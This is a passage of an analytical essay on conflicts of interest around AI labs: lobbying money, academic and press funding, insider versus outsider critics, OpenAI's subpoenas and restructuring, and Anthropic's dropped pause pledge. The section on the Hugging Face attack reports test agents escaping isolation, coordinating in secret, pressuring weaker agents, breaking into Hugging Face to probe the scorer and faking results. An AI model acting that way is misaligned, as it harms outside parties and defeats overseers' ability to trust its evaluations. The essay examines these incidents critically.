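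The restriction matters less than it might seem, because a nonprofit of this kind generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. If that limit applies here, each dollar that Anthropic gives for public education could let the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Education is also hard to separate from electioneering. One of the group's advertisements, which told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like" a particular congressman and asked them to call him about AI safeguards, doesn't necessarily count as political activity.

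### Do safety rules help the labs that ask for them?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that would benefit it. The economic argument behind this charge is sound. If audits and safety reports cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion. The large company might gladly pay that to eliminate a smaller competitor.

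A month later, a conservative critic of the White House's policy called Sacks "a representative of Big Tech", according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Both accusations could be accurate whether or not the rules are any good.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the recent laws mostly exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires a published safety framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but a law can still favour one large company over another. Anthropic already publishes such a framework, so a requirement to publish one creates less work for it than for a competitor that doesn't.

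Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block releases could fall hardest on whichever lab has the most capable model, which may well be Anthropic, so it is difficult to explain as a trick against competitors. But the company also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, and measures to stop others from copying its models by training on their answers. Those would mainly hurt Chinese developers and do Anthropic very little harm. They may be good policy too, but Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour them, so a legislator should want support for them from people who don't compete with Chinese labs.

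Asking for strict rules also carries little risk while they are unlikely to pass. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, about 0.05% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Leading the Future's backers deserve the same scrutiny. They are right that a single national law would be simpler than fifty different ones, but a weak one would also save the companies they own a lot of trouble.

### Academics

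Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined whether university experts are financially independent of large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from any of 14 such companies, and then for past jobs or student funding from them.

| Professors with enough published information | Direct funding from a technology company | Any financial tie, past or present |
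|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages have become well known, but they leave out the many professors whose websites gave too little information about their funding. Abdalla and Abdalla could confirm direct funding for 29% of all 267 professors. The true figure is between the two, because people who win a company's award tend to advertise it. The higher figure for ethics is no sign that companies singled out ethicists, because 48 of the 83 professors with known funding across all of AI had also received company money, which is again 58%.

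The study's biggest limitation is that it counted ties without comparing what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that company money shapes research questions even if nobody intends it to, and supported this with examples and a comparison to the tobacco industry. They admitted choosing tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, which is odd in an argument for less biased judgement. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that Mohamed Abdalla became disillusioned with Google after interning there. The study's broad definition of a tie includes internships, so he has one himself, and it evidently did not make him sympathetic to the industry.

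*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in products people already use. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use or copyright.

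Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, which probably contribute. But the figure for academic papers was only 6%, so professors neglected the same subjects almost as badly. Lack of data may explain much of this, since only the companies can see how people use their products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies in general control the evidence regulators would need and provide much of the research funding. Strauss and colleagues have interests too. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company, and publishers have a stake in how seriously people take copyright.

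Public funding can't easily replace company funding. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by big tech companies attract more citations and are more insular. Companies may pick stronger researchers, so the citations don't prove that money bought influence. Most conferences need sponsors, but *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) found little research on how sponsorship affects them.

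### Journalists

News organisations have financial interests both in favour of AI labs and against them. The Financial Times, News Corp and The Atlantic have licensed their articles to OpenAI, while The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in 2023. Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, a week after its reporter Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's internal exit papers. The two companies were presumably negotiating while she worked on the story, but Vox still ran it and has since added a note about the deal to its coverage of OpenAI. That is reassuring about Vox, but readers can't see which stories editors decide not to pursue.

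Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and funds reporters in other newsrooms. Its rules bar money from frontier labs and their employees but allow money from Coefficient Giving, whose biggest donor was an early investor in Anthropic. This funding is most likely to affect which subjects reporters choose. They may write more about the risk of an AI catastrophe and less about AI's effect on electricity bills, even if every article is accurate.

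Bias in favour of Anthropic would be more worrying, but Transformer's record gives some evidence against it. Its story about the donation to Public First Action embarrassed both Anthropic and the campaign for stricter rules, and in it Transformer acknowledged that its earlier coverage had made the same mistake as everyone else's.

### Why opposing interests do not cancel out

If the labs play the danger down and campaigners play it up, the truth need not lie halfway between them, because the two biases may differ in size. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the lab says 1%, and its critics say 30%. The midpoint is over 15%, a much worse estimate than the lab's. If the true chance were 25%, the critics would be much closer. An outsider can't tell which of these is the case by counting conflicts of interest.

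Opponents can also share an interest. Leading the Future and Public First backed competing candidates, but NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that get most of their money from the technology industry. Neither network had much reason to side with the voters who, according to Stan, rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the night those candidates competed.

Rivals are most useful when they uncover evidence that others can check. Musk's lawsuit revealed Brockman's personal journals, as well as messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed their common competitor. No neutral observer would have had the money or the motive to get them.

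Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability solely because it was funded by Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google. They noticed that they had the same complaint about research funded by Google. In both cases the funding is a good reason to check the work, but it can't show that a particular finding is false.

Someone's motive can make their claim worthless as evidence without making the opposite claim more likely. If a campaigner would call a lab reckless whatever it did, her saying so isn't evidence either way. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that the lab was reckless should stay at 30% rather than drop to 5% because she is biased. If she then produces one of the lab's internal test reports, people can examine it without trusting her.

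## What does an outside position give a critic, and what does it cost?

Working outside the labs can make criticism more useful, though outsiders have interests too. An outsider can publish without an employer's approval and can reach conclusions that would be painful for an employee. Her mistakes may also differ from those of the people she criticises. These benefits don't always come together. A former employee may still be bound by confidentiality, and an academic who can publish anything may have picked up most of her opinions from friends at a lab.

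### Freedom to publish

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. In his last role there, he advised executives and the board on "AGI readiness", meaning how well prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. One reason he gave in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* was that he could not publish on all the subjects he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people examined whatever it released. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him.

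Tom Cunningham, an economist, complained more bitterly. Before he left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message accusing it of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging work on AI's negative effects, according to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company, even though she sat on the board that was supposed to oversee him.

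A participant in a later forum discussion noticed that Brundage had criticized OpenAI harshly and often on his blog since he left. He may have held those opinions all along but been unable to publish them while he worked there. He may also have changed his mind, or OpenAI may have given him new reasons to criticize it. Only in the first case did the public gain criticism that OpenAI's rules had been holding back.

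Brundage also expected to be more believable outside OpenAI. He wanted to persuade governments that AI was improving quickly and that they should hurry, and people often dismiss that claim as hype when it comes from someone in the industry. OpenAI offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and it would have no right to review what he published. He put off the decision because accepting might compromise his independence or make it look compromised. Soon after leaving, he faced the same choice as the evaluators who depend on labs for access.

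### Freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure he had not entirely managed it while working closely with its people every day. This benefit of leaving is separate from the freedom to publish, because it would help even someone who published nothing.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of its competitors. They justify building dangerous technology by saying that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. If OpenAI turns out to be reasonably well-intentioned, that justification weakens, and people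 who think of themselves as altruists have to consider that their work may have done harm. Zarkesh found this deeply unsettling. He had doubts while he was at Anthropic, but says he did not realize the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

Jacob Coxon made a similar observation in an interview with Axios the day after he resigned from Anthropic. He said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped justify pushing ahead. The observation has some support because two former employees made it, though Zarkesh wrote more than two months later and could easily have read the interview.

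It is harder to know whether Zarkesh judges Anthropic more accurately now. In the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with staff of other labs, AI safety people and journalists, so he may have exchanged one set of influences for another. He also has a reason to defend his decision to leave a company that was about to become one of the most valuable in the world. It counts in his favour that he still praises Anthropic at length, for instance for letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next big training run.

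People inside the labs can also reach frightening conclusions, and some have voiced them without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly told Coxon that he was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within a decade at more than 10% unless governments regulate it better or the labs slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, said 70%, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

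Lab employees seem able to conclude that AI is extremely dangerous. They probably find it much harder to conclude that their own company is making things worse, because the natural next step is to leave. A campaigner would instead find it painful to conclude that the danger is small. Being independent of a lab mostly helps people reach conclusions that the lab would dislike.

### What different mistakes are worth

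Suppose 20 safety researchers at one lab each estimate the chance that a new model will do serious harm, and the public relies on their average. If their errors were unrelated, they would mostly cancel out. But the researchers read the same internal documents, talk at lunch and own the same shares, so when one of them is too optimistic, the others probably are too. The usual measure of this is the correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two people's errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.

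The effect on the average is easy to work out. Call the variance (the average squared error) of a single judge σ². Averaging k independent judges reduces it to σ²/k. For n equally accurate judges whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

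If the correlation ρ between any two researchers' errors is 0.5, the 20 researchers count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent judges. A twenty-first researcher would raise this from 1.905 to 1.909, and hiring a thousand more would still leave it below 2. But one outsider who is just as accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise it to 2.9.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ among AI researchers, so 0.5 is an assumption. The comparison doesn't depend much on it, though.

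| Assumed correlation among insiders | What 20 insiders are worth | What a twenty-first insider adds | What one uncorrelated outsider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.015 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.0007 | 1 |

The outsider adds the equivalent of one independent judge only if people give her estimate the right weight. When ρ is 0.5, that weight is about a third of the total, and the 20 insiders share the rest. If a reporter instead gives all 21 opinions equal weight, the group is equivalent to only 2.1 independent judges, and most of her contribution is lost.

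The outside critic may also be less accurate than the insiders, because she knows less about the model. If her typical error is twice as large as theirs, she adds a quarter of a judge, which is still nearly sixty times as much as another insider would add. If she is as accurate as they are, but her errors have a correlation of 0.25 with theirs because she trained with some of them and lives with another, she adds only about 0.3 of a judge. Outside safety researchers and lab staff often live and work closely together, so many outsiders probably add much less than the table suggests.

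A bias that everyone shares doesn't average out. If the true risk is 4% and everybody's estimates scatter around 2%, the average of a million estimates will be very close to 2%. Anyone who works on AI, inside a lab or outside, has chosen to spend a career on it and so may overrate how powerful it will become. Adding more outsiders who made the same choice would not correct this. Someone who has never found AI especially interesting might help more, even if she made larger mistakes.

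### Jacob Coxon after Anthropic

Coxon's resignation shows how complicated independence can be. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched to safety research there, but this did not relieve his sense of impending doom. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving and said both companies were "gambling with our lives".

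In *Scoop*, the Axios interview, Mills (2026) said that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he could say he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation, but he kept his OpenAI shares. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore a judgement about the race, which he was well placed to make, and not a report of misconduct he had witnessed. He rejected the word "whistleblower" for the same reason.

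According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to get regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people spread his statements quickly, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism. But the help they gave with publicity after the decision is poor evidence that someone else made it.

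At Stanford on 9 November, he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted that he was keeping them. "I like money, bro," he said, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). People mocked him for it, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he has not named. If he keeps the promise, his only interest in OpenAI's share price will be charitable, like the interest Anthropic staff have in the shares they have pledged.

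He also plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps doing research. He would then depend on donors who worry about AI, so what he wrote in September may be better evidence of his own opinion than what he writes later.

### What outsiders give up

Outside critics most obviously lose access to information. In November Coxon drew attention to a chart, apparently from Anthropic's presentation to investors, and said it had been an important factor in his decision to leave. It showed how much the company had reduced the computing power it needs to train a given model. The curve rose steeply from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis had no numbers, and according to a footnote the points were approximate and only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content at all. A former Anthropic engineer replied that this was ordinary legal wording and that people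 should take the chart seriously.

Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute numbers but would not break his confidentiality agreement, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). A few of those figures might have settled the argument. He knew more than the other critics but was less free to speculate in public. What he knows will also go out of date, probably within months.

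Brundage accepted in 2024 that he would lose access to some information, but he thought the public already had plenty of evidence that governments should act quickly. He added that the labs' unreleased models were not far ahead of the ones anyone could use. His point about public evidence still seems right, but his point about unreleased models is much weaker two years later, now that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

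Labs can choose to reduce this disadvantage. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which he says are among the most closely guarded numbers in the industry. He also points out that OpenAI may expect a slowdown agreement based on that measure to favor it over its rivals.

Outsiders also lose influence, because they have to persuade journalists, voters or legislators before a lab has any need to listen. At OpenAI, Brundage could tell the board directly what the company needed to do. His teams had started its programme of outside testing and led work on its first several system cards, the documents that describe a new model's risks. When he left, OpenAI divided his AGI Readiness team among other groups. Another member, Rosie Campbell, soon resigned too, saying she could no longer see a place for herself to continue that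 kind of work.

Leaving a lab can also mean giving up a lot of money. By the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, most of Coxon's former colleagues had become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *« Dingue » de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Coxon spent the day with protesters outside the headquarters. His OpenAI shares must have made it easier to give up Anthropic's, and an engineer with debts and small children might well have waited the two months. If so, many of the people who can afford to criticise the labs will already be financially comfortable because of them.

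### OpenAI's subpoenas

Criticising a lab can also bring legal trouble. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, said in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin himself.

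On 19 August another man with legal papers came looking for Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group had produced a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). By October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the subpoenas far too broad and suspected that OpenAI wanted to intimidate them.

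OpenAI denied this. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to preserve evidence for that case and find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure.

This explanation is partly fair. If a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, the public would have wanted to know, and Encode's brief gave the company some reason to ask. Calvin replied that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not exist. But he said that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Those messages seem to have little to do with whether Musk was funding Encode. Encode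 was then supporting the bill that became SB 53. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

The explanation fits the Midas Project less well. Johnston said his group had never taken money from Musk or even spoken to him, and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He had publicly said that Musk ran xAI badly enough to make OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

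A subpoena can discourage criticism even if the company sending it doesn't intend that. If a lawyer needs 50 hours at $600 an hour to answer one, the bill is $30,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but serious for a group with one employee. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage, and wondered whether making a group uninsurable might silence it more effectively than frightening it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons charity leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, and some of those leaders may soon want to apply to it for grants.

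### The case for working inside

These disadvantages help explain why many people who fear AI choose to work for the companies building it. They argue, with good reason, that the labs make the most important decisions about AI, often before outsiders know there is anything to decide, and that the law still leaves most of those decisions to the labs. Brundage made this point as he was leaving OpenAI, writing that because regulation determined so little, each employee's care and the culture they created together mattered a great deal. He thought that in many or most cases people should take a job at OpenAI if they could get one, though he was more inclined to recommend outside work for policy research than for safety and security.

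If everyone who worries about catastrophe resigns, the labs will probably continue with people who worry less. Somebody also has to find out how to control very capable systems. Joe Carlsmith argued, when he joined Anthropic, that most plans for slowing AI down only give this research more time, so it would be rash to rely on a slowdown alone. He thought labs could also help bring about a slowdown by showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting good regulation. He also thought a person could do good at a company that was harmful on balance, if their own work made things better.

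The calculation about correlated judges applies only to opinions, so it does not refute any of this. A twenty-first safety researcher at Anthropic may add almost nothing to what the public knows about the risk but still fix a dangerous flaw that the other twenty had no time for. The argument is strongest for jobs like that one, which require access to the lab's own models and which a less careful person would otherwise do badly. It was much weaker for Coxon's old job in pretraining, which made the models more capable.

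But the argument has no natural stopping point. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable AI at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. At each stage, people who believed Anthropic was more responsible than its rivals had an altruistic reason to keep it competitive. Zarkesh accepts that a leading position has value, but he was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would risk falling behind. A list of reasons to quit, like the one an Anthropic employee wrote before joining, could help here.

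### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation deteriorates, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously if they believe the person complaining may leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty can help by keeping them long enough to be heard, provided they might still leave.

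OpenAI's staff demonstrated this in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI was worth very little without them. However, they used it to defeat directors whose duty was to put safety ahead of profit, and the crisis had endangered a sale of employees' shares. Nobody has yet organised a threat on that scale to make a lab more cautious.

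A single safety researcher has much less power. Her threat to quit is believable only if she could bear to lose her unvested shares, and Anthropic loses so few of the people it wants to keep that it has had little practice in taking such threats seriously. A researcher can also speak up without making a threat. When OpenAI's subpoenas became public, Joshua Achiam, who had taken over some of Brundage's projects there, wrote that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so.

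Hirschman also saw that leaving works differently when the harm spreads beyond the organisation. A customer of a bad restaurant can eat elsewhere, but a researcher who leaves a lab remains exposed to whatever the lab builds. That gives her a good reason to stay and argue. It can also become an excuse, since the worse things get, the more she can tell herself that she is needed. Hirschman's example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, listened politely and carried on with the war. A lab's safety team could end up in the same role. To tell whether it had, outsiders would need to know which decisions the team had changed, not just how many members it had.

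Departures can encourage the people who remain. Brundage urged his colleagues to speak their minds and warned them against groupthink, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. Coxon, quoted in Mint, asked researchers at the labs whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" and suggested they use the moment to demand different conditions.

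An employee can't repeat a resignation the way they can a complaint, so its timing matters. Brundage left after he had told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to hear. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and in its safety work for a week when he left, so the company had hardly any time to respond to him. But he believed highly dangerous systems might exist by the end of 2027, and on that timetable he could not have waited long for an answer.

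## What has independent criticism of the labs changed?

People who leave a lab to criticise it give up a good deal, so it matters whether labs ever change course as a result. When a lab does, its critics tend to claim the credit, while the lab may say that it had planned the change all along. This is hard to settle because nobody can directly observe what the lab would have done without the criticism. It helps to ask who the critics were, what they had access to, and what other pressures the lab faced at the time.

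The famous cases are also a poor sample, because journalists write about an open letter that seems to have stopped a company and seldom about the dozens that nobody at the company read. OpenAI's restructuring, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's change of safety policy are three selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often criticism succeeds. They are more useful for showing how criticism works, partly because Anthropic's critics did not get what they wanted.

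### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but kept the nonprofit in control. In 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would hold shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

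In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, Fortune reported. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), relied mostly on what OpenAI had published or said in public. Sam Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. The signatories asked why the safeguards he had praised had become obstacles a year later.

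Their legal argument started from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Building the technology is only a means to that end. The nonprofit's directors owe the public a duty to pursue this purpose, and the two attorneys general can enforce it. But the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong. The signatories concluded that giving such a company control would threaten the charitable purpose, and that no sum of money could make up for it.

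OpenAI's leaders had predicted that the technology might produce almost unlimited wealth and also do grievous harm. Anyone who believed them had reason to think control was worth more than the shares. This claim about money is still the hardest to accept, because a charity with tens of billions of dollars could do a great deal of good.

The former employees' interests differed. Any who still held OpenAI equity might have gained from a structure that investors preferred, which makes their opposition more credible. Others may have left on bad terms. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, gave a simpler motive in a statement quoted by NBC DFW: "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed."

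On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as telling employees that the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and with both attorneys general. Companies rarely give critics even this much credit, but OpenAI also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because admitting that Elon Musk's lawsuit had influenced it would have helped a competitor in court. Musk was suing to block the same plan, with support from Meta and some former OpenAI staff, and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

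The letter probably didn't cause the reversal by itself. It appeared only weeks beforehand, and the attorneys general had each spent months investigating the restructuring by the time OpenAI completed it in October, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The signatories may have given the officials better arguments, or made it more embarrassing for them to approve the original plan. The officials' power to block the plan was probably decisive, though their talks with OpenAI are not public.

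The critics also won less than the announcement suggested. SiliconANGLE (2025) found that the revised plan kept every other step of the original, including the reported removal of the cap on investors' returns. The signatories had listed that cap among the safeguards at risk. The nonprofit ended up with formal control of the company and a stake worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's. Control protects the public only if the directors are willing to use it, and they may hesitate after the board's failure to remove Altman in 2023.

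### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could exploit known software flaws. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, METR publicly called for independent investigations into such incidents, covering the agents' behaviour and its causes in training. OpenAI agreed to part of this.

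*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions, six of which closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack and the origins of the behaviour in training. The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

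OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, except the general terms of the work. It also limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the models' written reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

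The investigators obtained many more transcripts by going back to OpenAI. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected more broadly and including some they already had. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages to each other at random and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This method would catch a large omission but could miss a small one. If 2% of messages came from missing transcripts, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13% of the time.

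Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the rest but would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing.

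The outside investigators and OpenAI gave different explanations of the attack. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the answer legitimately. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

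If models steal answers, a lab can lock the answers away, but if they try to fool whatever is grading them, the lab also has to doubt the records it uses to judge them. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The investigators found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Both statements could be accurate, since graders may use a different record and the fakes were small tests, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would have been more reassured.

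The outsiders also reported what instructions OpenAI had given the agents. OpenAI's own account had left these out, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route.

OpenAI was more open than might have been expected about its own mistakes, most of which outsiders had no permission to study. It disclosed that on 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios reported the missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public therefore learned more about the company's failures from OpenAI than from METR and Redwood, who revealed more about the agents.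 Nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of those failures, because the investigators did not see its report before publication.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Outside critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz saw this as a broken promise, but Anthropic has not restored the pledge. The critics could compare the old and new policies but had no access to the discussions that led to the change. Many of them belong to a community whose members have friends at Anthropic, which would, if anything, have made their criticism gentler.

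Anthropic's main reason, that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on, could be correct. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if Anthropic stays in front, 6% if it stops and a less careful company takes over, and 2% if it stops and the others follow. Stopping would then be safer only if it had more than a 50% chance of persuading the others to stop, and most people would probably put that chance much lower.

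However, the argument depends heavily on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. If the risk is 4% whichever company leads, stopping is safer whenever there is any chance that others will follow. Anthropic's employees have strong reasons to believe they are the careful ones, and outsiders can't easily check. The company also knew about competition and slow governments when it published the first version of the policy in 2023, so people who trusted the pledge could reasonably assume it already allowed for both.

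Criticism may have affected how Anthropic made the change. In late 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the company of quietly weakening earlier versions of the policy, for example by removing a commitment to plan for pauses. The following February, Anthropic weakened the policy much further, but announced this openly and in advance. That openness may also have had other causes, since such a large change would have been hard to hide and California had just begun to require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

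Anthropic became more cautious in some ways later in the year. It agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and it delayed its next big training run, according to its former employee Shaya Zarkesh. By then its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Those incidents are a more likely cause of this caution than complaints about the wording of a policy.

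### When critics were wrong

Outsiders made mistakes in these cases too. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. This was a sensible reading of what the two companies had disclosed. Four weeks later, the magazine published METR and Redwood's different explanation in Forlini's article. Early accounts also greatly understated the number of attackers. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible.

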